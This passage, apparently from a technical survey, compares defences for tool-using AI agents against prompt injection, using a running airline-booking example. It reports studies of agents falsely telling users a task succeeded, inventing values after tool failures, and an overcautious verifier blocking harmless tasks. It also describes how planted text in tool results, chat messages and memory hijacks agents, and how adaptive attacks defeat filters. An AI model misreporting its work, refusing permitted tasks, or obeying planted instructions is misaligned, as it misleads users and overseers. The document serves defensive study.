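Some other simple measures do less damage to ordinary work. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports AgentDojo's published runs on 76 tasks, where an undefended agent solved 67.1% of harmless tasks. Repeating the user's request raised this to 82.9%, but 25.4% of attacks still succeeded. With a tool filter, in which a model chooses the relevant tools before the agent starts, the agent solved 69.7% of harmless tasks and 6.5% of attacks succeeded. Such a filter would do little for the airline, because its customer asked for a cancellation and `cancel_booking`, the tool the attacker needs, would stay available.

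### Rewriting the result

Bhagwatkar and colleagues propose two "firewalls" between the agent and its tools. The output firewall, or sanitiser, is a language model that receives the user's task and each tool result, and removes any suspicious instructions from the result before the agent sees it. The input firewall takes the arguments of outgoing tool calls and removes private data that the task doesn't need.

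On AgentDojo, the sanitiser alone reduced attack success from 57.7% to zero. The agent solved 74.1% of harmless tasks, compared with 83.0% without the sanitiser. Adding the input firewall lowered success on harmless tasks to 58.4% and couldn't improve security, since the sanitiser already stopped every attack. On τ-bench, the sanitiser again stopped every attack, and success on harmless tasks was 59.1%, slightly higher than without it.

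For the airline, a sanitiser would ideally delete the agency's line and keep the purchase time and fare. It might also delete a genuine remark such as "call the customer before any change", because it looks just like an instruction. Such deletions rarely caused problems on AgentDojo, but AgentDojo contains few helpful instructions to delete. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found nine harmless tasks that repeatedly went worse with the sanitiser, and traced only two of them to deleted content.

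The sanitiser needs an extra model call for every tool result. GPT-4o generated 2.7 times as many output tokens with the sanitiser as without it. Kim and colleagues found that PromptArmor, a similar defence that has a language model inspect every result, increased running time on harmless tasks to 1.8 to 2.4 times the normal level.

### Why the benchmarks were too weak

The sanitiser used one general prompt, which Bhagwatkar and colleagues hadn't tuned to any benchmark or model. When the sanitiser scored perfectly, they concluded that the benchmarks were too easy. Most of the attacks were fixed texts with obvious wording or formatting, which a language model can easily recognise.

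They also found faults in the scoring:

- In AgentDojo, some injections overwrite information that the agent needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so the task fails even if the agent ignores the attack. Some scoring programs also fail a run because the agent sent one extra message. Correcting these faults raised GPT-4o's success under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.
- Agent Security Bench forces the attacker's tools into the agent's selection and then counts any use of them as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.
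- InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the agent completes its task, so a filter that deleted everything would score perfectly.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked AgentDojo's Slack agent in three stages, the last of which adapted to the defence. In total, 30.0% of attacks succeeded against the sanitiser and 75.5% against PromptArmor.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, extended this kind of test to ten defences and five agent models. Their program keeps revising an injection and learns only whether each version worked. These are the attack success rates for four of the defences, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

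| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, a classifier | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI, a classifier | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter, a sanitiser | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT, which holds the agent to a plan and rules | 2.6% | 6.4% |

A fixed attack can also have a low success rate because of the agent's model rather than the defence. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases without a defence, so even an ineffective defence would appear to work well.

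Attacks are most likely to get through when the user's request is vague. PIGuard missed 17.3% of adaptive attacks when the user had specified both the action and its details, but 54.2% when the user had let outside content determine the action, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. An item planted on such a list can look like ordinary data. The airline customer's request falls in between, because it specifies the action but not the booking number.

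### Passing on only the fields the task needs

A filter has to recognise hostile text, but a parser only has to recognise the data that the agent wants. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, have a language model answer three questions when the agent is about to call a tool:

- What data should come back?
- What format should it have?
- What limits should its values satisfy?

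After the call, the model extracts the data that fits these answers, and the agent never sees the rest.

This works for short values such as dates and email addresses, but not when the task needs a long text, such as an email to summarise. For those cases, Yu and colleagues add a trigger test. They show the text to a model and see whether it responds with a tool call. If it doesn't, the text goes to the agent; otherwise, the software either returns an error or asks the model to remove the part that caused the call.

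They tested the combination on AgentDojo. The attack figures here are for the strongest of three fixed attacks.

| Agent model | Attack success | Harmless tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% → 0.5% | 61.9% → 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.2% → 0.0% | 49.5% → 28.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8% → 0.1% | 83.5% → 45.4% |

The trigger test causes much of the loss because it sometimes removes ordinary data that the agent needs. When the parser could read the whole conversation, parsing alone with Qwen3-32B kept success on harmless tasks at 72.2%, and on average fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded. Parsing takes two extra model calls per tool result, and the trigger test adds one or two more.

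The airline could do this with less computation by using ordinary code. A booking record has fixed fields, so the code can pass on the booking number, purchase time and fare and leave out the remarks. Instructions hidden in the remarks can't change what the code does, and the code adds almost no delay. The airline would need a language model only when the task involves free text, for instance if the customer asks what the travel agency wrote.

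Parsing doesn't protect against a false value of the right type. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user wants to pay a doctor, and the planted text gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The attack succeeds because the address has the expected format and the agent calls no unexpected tool. Catching the false address requires checking it against a second source, as with the wrong fare.

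### Asking what is driving the call

Checking every tool result is wasteful if most are harmless. CausalArmor (Kim et al.) instead waits until the agent proposes a privileged call, such as a payment or a deletion, then estimates whether the user's request or a tool result is driving that call.

Let $Y$ be the proposed call, $|Y|$ its length in tokens, and $C$ everything the agent has read. To measure the influence of one part $X$, the software removes it and computes how much less likely the call becomes:

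$$\bar\Delta_X = \frac{\log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)}{|Y|}$$

It does this for the user's request $U$ and for each tool result $S$, and flags any result for which

$$\bar\Delta_S > \bar\Delta_U - \tau$$

The default margin $\tau$ is zero, so a result is suspect if it matters more than the request. Many commercial models don't expose the necessary probabilities, so a smaller open model computes them in one batch.

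When CausalArmor flags a tool result, a sanitiser cleans only that result. CausalArmor also blanks out the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the result, because the agent may already have made the planted instruction part of its plan. The agent then chooses its next call again. Without the blanking, the average attack success rate was 1.75% instead of 0.29%.

On AgentDojo's standard attack, the results were:

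| Agent model | Attack success | Harmless tasks solved | Running time on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5% → 0.6% | 53.6% → 56.3% | 1.30 times normal |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.3% → 0.0% | 89.4% → 82.5% | 1.27 times |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1% → 0.1% | 92.8% → 86.6% | 1.22 times |

The two stronger models already resisted most of these attacks, so the defence improved their security only slightly, and it lowered their success on ordinary tasks by 6 or 7 points. The benefit was larger on DoomArena, a harder test in which an attacking model follows a retail conversation and changes the product catalogue. Attack success against Gemini 3 Pro fell from 88.9% to 3.65%, while success on harmless tasks fell only from 73.6% to 71.0%.

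Kim and colleagues also derive a bound on the chance that an attack succeeds at some point in a run:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) \le T \cdot |\mathcal{Y}_{\text{mal}}| \cdot e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps and $|\mathcal{Y}_{\text{mal}}|$ the number of harmful calls available. The margin $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent prefers the right call once the suspect text is gone, and $\gamma$ is the extra margin after sanitising. With ten steps, three harmful calls and a combined margin of 7, the bound is 2.7%. The bound assumes the sanitiser works, so it can't be used as evidence that a sanitiser works.

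In the airline case, CausalArmor would act when the agent proposes cancelling the second booking. The number of that booking comes from the remarks, so removing the record should make the call much less likely. But the customer's request for a cancellation also supports the call, so the difference would probably be smaller than for a payment nobody had mentioned. Legitimate calls can trigger the test too, since the agent also gets the right booking number from a tool result. A false alarm causes some delay but doesn't block the call. Kim and colleagues advise using CausalArmor alongside least privilege and user confirmation.

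### Verifying a path before taking it

Planted instructions can also arrive in a tool's description or in an error message, where they look like rules for using the tool. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, designed their system for these cases as well. It works in four steps:

1. A model derives an outline of the task and a set of constraints from the user's request alone.
2. A sanitiser rewrites tool descriptions and tool feedback as neutral statements, without commands or urgency.
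3. The agent proposes several possible sequences of actions without carrying any of them out.
4. A verifier rejects any sequence that breaks a constraint or isn't needed for the request. If none is left, the agent goes back and proposes others.

Lin and colleagues built SIREN, a benchmark with 959 attacks through tool descriptions, return values and error messages, and 949 through ordinary data from AgentDojo.

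| Agent model | Success of attacks through tools | Success of attacks through data | Harmless tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 73.8% → 8.1% | 38.9% → 0.3% | 79.6% → 74.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.9% → 12.0% | 16.7% → 0.2% | 65.3% → 40.8% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the large loss for Gemini to an overcautious verifier. Stopping an attack also didn't usually mean that the agent completed the user's task. With VIGIL, Qwen3-max completed the task and resisted the attack in only 27.5% of the attacks through tools, compared with 16.0% without VIGIL.

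Exploring several paths takes extra computation, but VIGIL stores the paths it has approved. Over 100 consecutive tasks, the average verification time became roughly constant, even with 3,074 tools. A new kind of task would still require the full computation.

For the airline, the constraints might allow one cancellation (of a booking made yesterday), one refund and one saved preference. A sequence that cancels the three-hour-old booking breaks the first constraint. But the constraints come from the customer's request, not the domain policy, so VIGIL would approve cancelling the 26-hour-old booking. Task Shield, the defence mentioned earlier that compares each call with the user's task, has the same limitation.

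### Tests with real accounts

AgentDojo and SIREN simulate email and banking. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) instead ran OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on a real server with test accounts for email and chat and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. They tried 169 attacks with five goals, such as forwarding a summary of the inbox or transferring money.

Attack success ranged from 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It depended heavily on where the text came from:

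| Source of the planted text | Number of attacks per model | Attack success across five models |
|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% |
| Links to code repositories | 4 | 50% to 100% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% to 50% |
| Emails | 50 | 2% to 20% |
| Public tutorial posts | 50 | 0% to 20% |

The group-chat result comes mainly from a fault in the software around the model. OpenClaw labelled tool outputs as tool results, but it labelled messages from anyone in the group as coming from the user, so even strangers who couldn't message the agent directly could give it orders. An airline should check how its software labels each input before it pays for a detector.

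Zhao and colleagues then added pattern matching on incoming text and fixed rules that could allow a tool call, block it or send it to a person. With GPT-5.3-Codex, attack success fell from 27.2% to zero. On a separate set of ordinary tasks, the defence interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls (1%), but many of the tools in those tasks had no rule like the seven that Zhao and colleagues wrote for the resources under attack. Because those seven rules were written for the attacked resources, the result mostly shows that rules work well against threats someone has anticipated. Zhao and colleagues also tested the defence with only one model.

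### Filter the text, or limit what it can do?

All the filters described here depend on a model or a pattern telling good text from bad, and an attacker can keep trying until something passes. The alternative is to assume that some hostile text will get through and design the agent so that it can't do much. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and others introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

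- A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in restricted Python.
- An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
- A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, but can't send instructions to the planner.
- Every value carries tags that record where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, policies written as Python functions check these tags.

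Planted text can therefore change a value but can't add a step. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) supports this with a proof that, in its model of such agents, changing data labelled untrusted can't affect any value that tests as trusted. The guarantee depends on the data being labelled correctly.

For the airline, the planner could write a program that looks up the customer's bookings, selects the one bought yesterday, and cancels it only if it was bought at most 24 hours ago. The line in the remarks can't add a second cancellation. But if the quarantined model read the whole record to decide which booking the customer meant, the line might cause it to return the wrong booking number. Ordinary code should make that selection from the purchase dates.

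CaMeL's main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this cost comparatively modest and expects it to fall as models get better at planning and writing code. Most of the figures suggest a larger cost:

- Bhagwatkar and colleagues list CaMeL at 53.6% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks and an undefended GPT-4o at 83.0%. They took the CaMeL figure from its developers, so the two test setups may differ. They also report that CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent.
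- In Lin and colleagues' tests, success on harmless tasks fell from 79.6% to 46.8% with Qwen3-max and from 65.3% to 30.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of their ten defences overall, but also the most costly to harmless tasks for four of the five models.

None of these agents uses a current frontier model, so the loss may already be smaller with newer models. Better planning can't remove all of it, though. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes tasks in which the untrusted data specifies the steps, as when a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file. A planner that can't read the file can't know the steps, however capable it is. Such tasks are rare in AgentDojo. According to Li and colleagues, only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. All 60 AgentDyn tasks do, and CaMeL's success rate fell sharply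 on them.

CaMeL also doesn't cover every source of text. In the SIREN tests with Qwen3-max, it stopped all attacks through data but only about three-quarters of those through tools, partly because its planner reads the tool descriptions. This matters less for an airline that writes its own tools. A bigger obstacle is that CaMeL doesn't fit a conversation with customers, and Kim and colleagues left it out of their DoomArena test for this reason. The airline would have to write a new plan after each message, as Soteria does.

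Restricting an agent doesn't have to reduce its usefulness this much. Ma and colleagues tested two lighter systems, Progent, the privilege system described earlier, and ROPE, which accepts a sensitive argument only if its value traces back to the user. On AgentDojo, each lowered success on harmless tasks by at most 7 points. Attack success stayed at or below 11% for every type of request, however vague, even when the attack adapted. AutoDojo and ROPE share several authors, so an independent test of ROPE would be valuable, but the Progent results support the same conclusion.

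The evidence therefore favours restricting what text in tool results can make an agent do, with filters as a second layer. For the airline, this means removing the remarks from the output of `get_booking` and using the provenance and confirmation checks described earlier. The provenance check alone wouldn't stop this attack if the other booking is also in the customer's profile, but a confirmation message that names the exact booking would show the customer that the agent has picked the wrong one.

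Filters are still useful when the agent has to read free text, because planted text can do harm without any tool call, and gates on `cancel_booking` and `issue_refund` would not prevent that harm. For example, the remarks could contain a false phone number for refunds, which the agent might repeat to the customer, or a false preference, which it might save for later sessions.

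## What can a check on the final answer catch?

A check on the final answer is the last chance to correct or withhold a false statement before the customer reads it, such as a wrong phone number from a booking's remarks. The agent's tools have already run by then, so the check can't reverse a refund that went to the wrong card. If the answer describes that refund accurately, most checks will pass it.

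Suppose the gates correctly blocked both `cancel_booking` and `issue_refund` for the 26-hour-old booking, but the agent still tells the customer, "Your refund is complete, and I've saved your preference for aisle seats." No money has moved, and the customer may not find out for weeks. Most output checks would let this answer through.

| Check | What it compares the answer with | Does it stop "Your refund is complete"? |
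|---|---|---|
| Structure | A schema | No, the answer is well formed |
| Personal data and secrets | Patterns and data types | No, it contains neither |
| Content classifier | Categories of harmful content | No, it is polite and harmless in tone |
| Grounding | Retrieved documents or tool results | Only if the check has this run's tool results |
| Domain policy | The airline's rules | Not reliably, because the rules cover who may have a refund and not whether one was paid |
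| Action log | The calls that completed | Yes |

### Format, private data and harmful content

Structure matters most when another program reads the answer. *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) attributes nearly 38% of task failures in production agent systems to parsing problems such as malformed JSON and missing fields. A customer can read an answer that a program couldn't parse, but the airline may still want the agent to list, in a separate field, the actions it claims to have taken, because software can check that list more easily than free text.

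Filters for personal data use pattern matching to find data in fixed formats, such as card numbers, and trained recognisers to find names and addresses. AWS suggests adding custom recognisers for an organisation's own data types and deciding whether to mask or block each type. The airline might mask all but the last four digits of a card number and block any answer that contains a password. Pattern matching can find a booking number but can't identify its owner, so the filter also needs a list of the logged-in customer's bookings.

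Content classifiers look for hate, violence, dangerous advice and similar harms. Two systems from 2023 shaped the current ones. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit that lets developers put programmable rules around a model, including on its output. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model trained to label a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. Later models of this kind include Llama Guard 2 and 3, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Aegis.

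Newer versions of Llama Guard aren't always better. *ExpGuard* (2026) tested classifiers on financial, medical and legal content, with thresholds set so that each flagged 1% of harmless responses. The original Llama Guard caught 35.0% of the harmful responses, Llama Guard 2 caught 14.0% and Llama Guard 3 caught 48.1%.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four dedicated classifiers and six general-purpose models on the same items from public safety benchmarks. The dedicated classifiers all raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, which flagged 32.9% of harmless items on average. But Llama Guard 3, one of the dedicated classifiers, missed 34.5% of the harmful items. ShieldGemma, another, missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. These classifiers date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

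Harmful answers from a customer-service agent are rare, so false alarms matter more than the benchmark scores suggest. Hu also tested gpt-5.4-mini, which flagged 9.7% of harmless items and missed 19.4% of harmful ones. If one in a thousand of the airline's answers were harmful, a classifier with those error rates would correctly flag about 81 of every 100,000 answers and wrongly flag about 9,690. The airline would probably see fewer false alarms than this, since the benchmark includes some harmless items because they look harmful. Even so, it should test a classifier on its own conversations before letting it block anything.

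### Does the evidence support the answer?

A grounding check compares the answer with source material. MiniCheck splits an answer into claims and checks whether the source supports each one. SelfCheckGPT instead has the model answer several times and treats disagreement between the answers as a sign that the model made something up, so it can miss an error that the model makes every time.

Finding the source in the agent's log isn't enough because, as Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of agent traces, a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it. For example, the agent may promise a refund after reading a booking record that doesn't show the customer is owed one.

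Whether the customer is owed one depends on the airline's rules, and a wrong answer can create a legal problem even if the agent calls no tool. Amazon sells Automated Reasoning checks for this case. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how they work.

The first stage happens before deployment. A language model splits the policy into passages and translates each into variables and logical rules, and software merges variables that mean the same thing. People can then read the rules in structured English, correct them and run test cases. Unlike the compilers described earlier, which turn a policy into gates on tool calls, this produces a set of rules for checking statements. The airline's set $M$ might include

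$$\text{basic} \land \text{hours} > 24 \Rightarrow \neg\text{refundable}$$

At runtime, language models translate the answer into premises $P$ and a conclusion $C$. "Your basic economy ticket is 26 hours old, so we can refund it" has the premises $\text{basic}$ and $\text{hours} = 26$ and the conclusion $\text{refundable}$. Three models translate the same text separately, and a solver tests whether their translations are logically equivalent. By default, all three must agree. The solver then tests the translation against the rules. These are its main verdicts, where $\models$ means "proves":

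| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | $M \land P \models C$ | "Your basic economy ticket is 26 hours old, so we can't refund it" |
| Invalid | $M \land P \models \neg C$ | "Your basic economy ticket is 26 hours old, so we can refund it" |
| Satisfiable | $M$ and $P$ prove neither $C$ nor $\neg C$ | "You have a basic economy ticket, so we can refund it" |
| Impossible | $M \models \neg P$ | "Since your 26-hour-old basic economy ticket is refundable, we'll pay your card" |
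| Translation ambiguous | The translations disagree | "You should be fine on the refund" |
| No translation | No variable fits the text | "Your refund is complete" |

A "satisfiable" verdict comes with two scenarios, one where the answer is right and one where it is wrong. Here the scenarios would differ in the ticket's age, so the agent could see what it left out.

Like the proofs about plans and tool calls, this check can't catch a wrong booking age, because the solver doesn't test whether the premises are true. In a similar example from AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, an answer that allows a student to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note can pass if the policy has no variable for whether the note is fake.

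### What 99% soundness means

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 answers to questions about policy documents. Of these, 377 were correct, and the researchers made most of the others by removing, changing or contradicting conditions in correct answers. They ran every method three times, for 1,689 decisions per method, and nobody corrected the translated policies by hand.

| Method | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
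|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 14.9% | 1.8% |
| The same, with a single translation | 28.0% | 4.8% |
| Three judge models, all agreeing | 32.4% | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 55.0% | 8.8% |
| RefChecker | 76.0% | 24.6% |
| MiniCheck | 84.4% | 34.9% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 86.3% | 21.1% |

An and colleagues measure success by soundness:

$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrong answers approved}}{\text{all decisions}} = 1 - \frac{10}{1689} = 99.4\%$$

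A check that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure, and one that approved everything would still score 67%, because two-thirds of the answers were correct. Of the 179 answers the service approved, 10 (5.6%) were wrong. It also withheld approval from 85% of the correct answers. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses, but accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all verdicts that were right, was 42.4% in this test.

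When the single Claude judge approved an answer, it was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 94.4% for Amazon's formal check, and the judge approved almost four times as many correct answers. The formal check's main advantages are therefore that it approves fewer answers and can show which rules led to each verdict. That record may be very useful to a bank's auditors, but less useful to an airline whose main rule compares two times.

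Correcting the policy by hand raised the share of correct answers approved from 25.0% to 45.5% in a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The work took several hours. The test had only 62 items, and only about a third of them were kept out of the correction process, so the gain on new questions may be smaller. One broad rule denied refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. It conflicted with a later exception for passengers who were denied boarding, so the service labelled a correct answer about denied boarding "impossible". The service also returned the two conflicting rules, which made the mistake easier to find.

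Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average and accepts only complete answers in US English. It returns a verdict but doesn't block answers, so the airline's software has to act on the verdict.

### Comparing the answer with what the agent did

The evidence for a claim about an event, such as "Your refund is complete", is in the tool log. Agents often make such claims even when the task has failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight models. In 45% of the failed airline runs, or about a tenth of all airline runs, the agent's last message reported success. Across the benchmark, the share of failures with such a message ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

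These figures may be somewhat high. Advani labelled runs automatically from the wording of the last message and the final score, so an agent that truthfully reported a forbidden cancellation could count as claiming false success. People who checked 200 of the failed runs agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

False success was much rarer in telecom, at 3% of failures. The simulated customer in that domain can check whether the phone works, which may discourage false reports, but telecom differs from the other domains in other ways too.

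Judge models were poor at detecting false successes. Advani tried five of them with several prompts and measured how well each ranked false successes above real ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. None exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification. They tended to take confident wording as evidence that the task was done. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen and took about a millisecond per run. When it flagged 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. However, half its flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

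*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) is more favourable to judges. Its judge generally detected when an agent claimed something that its tool calls didn't support, such as an email that mentioned an attached handbook when the agent had attached nothing. The two results may differ because a judge can tell whether an email has an attachment from the tool call alone, but has to know the correct outcome to decide whether a whole task succeeded.

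For the airline, ordinary code can answer the narrow question. Let $L$ be the log of calls and $c$ a claim about a refund. The claim is supported if

$$\exists e \in L:\; e.\text{tool} = \texttt{issue\_refund} \,\land\, e.\text{booking} = c.\text{booking} \,\land\, e.\text{amount} = c.\text{amount} \,\land\, e.\text{status} = \text{completed}$$

If the claim gives no amount, the code can skip that condition. The status must be "completed" because a call can also fail, finish only in part or have an unknown outcome. *HINTBench* (2026) counts it as a false report when an agent presents any of these as success, such as when it says an order has gone through but the order is still a draft. The airline should also run the comparison in the other direction, because the customer needs to know about any cancellation that the answer leaves out.

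The booking number in the formula also matters. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, point out that a citation or log can be genuine without supporting the claim. For example, refunding a seat upgrade last week would leave a real log entry, but that entry wouldn't support a claim about today's booking. They propose tying each claim to its exact source text, the version of that source, and the steps that came before the claim.

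In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) tested a related design. The software that runs the tools signs a receipt for every call with a key that the model doesn't have. The receipt records the tool, the number of results and selected facts, such as a price. The model labels each claim in its answer as a tool result, an inference or something else, and names the receipt it is based on. Code then looks up the receipt and checks the claim against it.

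This check caught 91% of the errors in a test on 1,200 answers with planted errors and 600 clean ones. It raised false alarms on 4% of the clean answers and added a delay of about 12 milliseconds. The six types of error were equally common, but their catch rates average 87%, which doesn't match the overall figure. Comparing each claim with the tool output by similarity of meaning caught 52%, with 18% false alarms. Real errors may be subtler than planted ones, and models left out the labels in 8% to 15% of answers. The airline probably doesn't need signatures if its log is somewhere the agent can't write to.

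A crude check on the final answer can be worse than none. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested a rule that withheld any answer containing a number that appeared in no tool result. With GPT-4o-mini, 56% of all answers were wrong, but only 24% of the answers the rule withheld were wrong. List numbering and parts of dates had triggered the rule. A better check first identifies what each number represents, so that it compares prices with prices and dates with dates.

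The software around the model causes some false reports. Gurram found that agents reported results without running any tool in up to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. Most of the models were small or old. In nearly all such runs by the commercial models, the model wrote a tool call and a final answer together, and the software accepted the answer without running the call. The airline can prevent this by rejecting any final answer that comes with an unrun tool call. The explicit failure messages recommended earlier also help, because agents invent a value or an excuse after 10% to 25% of tool failures, according to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026).

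### Streaming the answer before the check has finished

Streaming leaves little time to check an answer. According to *Streaming vs Blocking*, OpenAI's guardrails library by default shows the customer nothing until every check has finished. With streaming, the output checks run while the text appears, so the customer may briefly see text that breaks a rule.

Amazon offers a compromise, which is to scan the answer in chunks as it streams. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default mode holds back one or more chunks, scans them and then releases them. A faster mode releases each chunk immediately and blocks later chunks if the scan finds a problem, but it can't mask personal data. For agents, the default interval between scans is 50 characters, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*.

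Checking a reply chunk by chunk works better for filtering out card numbers than for checking meaning. One chunk could offer a refund and the next add "only if you bought the ticket less than 24 hours ago". The first chunk is a false promise on its own, but waiting for the second before checking loses most of the speed gained by streaming. The airline could stream general explanations and, whenever the agent has tried to change something with a tool call, hold back the message that follows until it has been checked against the log. That check takes milliseconds, so the customer waits mainly for the model to finish writing.

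### Rewrite, refuse or try again

When a check fails, the software can refuse to send the answer or have the model rewrite it. Refusing is safer when the answer leaks a password, but it would be a poor choice for the false refund claim because the customer wouldn't learn that the booking still stands or that the agent saved the seat preference.

Rewriting works better when the check explains the fault. An and colleagues used policies from six businesses and gave the solver's feedback to a model that revised its answers. After three rounds, the share of valid answers had risen from 9% to 46%. Within five rounds, 69% of the answers with missing conditions became valid. Only 25% of the ambiguous answers and none of the impossible ones did, because the fault there was often in the translated policy.

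A retry loop also gives the model repeated chances to produce wording that the check accepts. On the 563 policy answers, a single judge model approved 42.0% at first, 94.6% after one revision and 99.8% after ten. After ten revisions, it had approved answers to all 14 questions that people had marked as unanswerable from the source, while Amazon's service approved an answer to one of them. A rising approval rate is therefore weak evidence that the answers are improving, particularly when the check is a judge model that responds to tone.

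For the airline, I would allow one rewrite, with the agent's tools switched off so that it can't try the refund again. The model would receive the log entries, which show that `cancel_booking` was blocked because the booking was 26 hours old, `issue_refund` was blocked, and `save_note` completed. If the new answer still claims a refund, the software should send a template filled in from those entries. Either way, the customer should read something like this: "I can't cancel or refund this booking, because you bought it 26 hours ago and the limit is 24 hours. Your booking is unchanged. I've saved your preference for aisle seats."

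## What should be checked before an agent writes to its memory?

The corrected answer tells the customer that the agent has saved a preference for aisle seats. Any mistake in that note will outlast the conversation. The agent will treat the note as fact in later sessions, usually without the text it came from, whereas a wrong answer misleads one customer once and the customer can question it.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) give the example in *MemoryDojo* of an email that misrepresents where a user wants invoices sent. An agent without memory might misdirect one invoice, but an agent that stores the instruction as a preference may misdirect every later one. To measure this, they joined AgentDojo tasks into 155 sequences of sessions, planted hostile text once in a tool result, and traced it through five memory systems, none of which was immune. The text could also spread, because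 an agent that acted on a bad note might record its own action as a new memory. Deleting the original note would then leave the copies in place.

The airline's agent is considering two notes for its memory, one that the customer prefers aisle seats and one that the customer is exempt from fees. The exemption claim might come from the customer's own message or from a line that a travel agency wrote in the booking's remarks. The domain policy lets the agent store only preferences that the customer states, so the agent should save the first note and refuse the second.

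### Four routes into memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four ways in which agents store content.

| Route | What starts the write | How the fee exemption could get in |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Someone tells the agent to remember something | The customer asks the agent to remember it |
| Automatic extraction | A standing instruction to save useful facts | The agent reads the remarks and saves the exemption as a fact |
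| Summarisation | The session ends, or the conversation outgrows the context | The summary of the conversation includes it |
| Learned procedure | The agent completes a task and saves the steps for reuse | A run that skipped a fee becomes the model for later ones |

Checking calls to `save_note` is not enough if the software that writes summaries bypasses that tool. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* warns against validating only what users type, because tool outputs, messages from other agents and merged old notes also enter memory. It recommends filtering events before the agent stores them and again before the system consolidates them into long-term records.

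How much an agent stores also affects its exposure to attack. Dash and colleagues attacked two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, running on the same model. The planted content entered OpenClaw's memory in 34% of cases and Hermes's in 67%. Once stored, it influenced a later session in 17% of cases for OpenClaw and 65% for Hermes. If each type of attack counts equally, about 5% of all attempts on OpenClaw and 43% of those on Hermes succeeded at both stages. Hermes saves more readily and loads its notes into every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves notes only when it calls a search tool. Restricting what an agent saves is therefore a defence in itself, although it also limits what the agent can usefully remember.

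Prompt injection detectors catch only some of these attacks. PromptArmor, one of the filters for tool results described earlier, caught 84% of attacks with visible signs such as explicit commands, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary content. For example, a claim that a passenger is exempt from fees contains no command to detect.

### What may the agent store at all?

Checking a memory write against a schema takes the least compute. AWS advises defining a schema for every type of memory input, with required fields, length limits and allowed values. The airline could replace free-text notes with a `seat_preference` field that accepts only "aisle", "window" or "none". The schema would then reject the fee exemption, however someone worded it.

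A personal assistant can't list in advance everything its user may want it to remember, so it needs more general rules. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, includes four tests that most notes must pass:

- The user stated or confirmed the fact explicitly.
- The note is about the right person.
- Recalling it would change a later answer, decision or action.
- The agent couldn't easily get it from another source.

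The seat preference passes all four tests, provided that the airline's customer profile doesn't already record it. One aisle-seat booking wouldn't be enough, because under the same rules a single purchase doesn't prove a lasting preference. The fee exemption fails the last test even if it is true, because the fares system already holds that information. A copy in memory would be redundant and could do harm once it was out of date.

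Some writes will be hard to classify. AWS suggests queuing these for human review, with the agent, session, time and source recorded for each.

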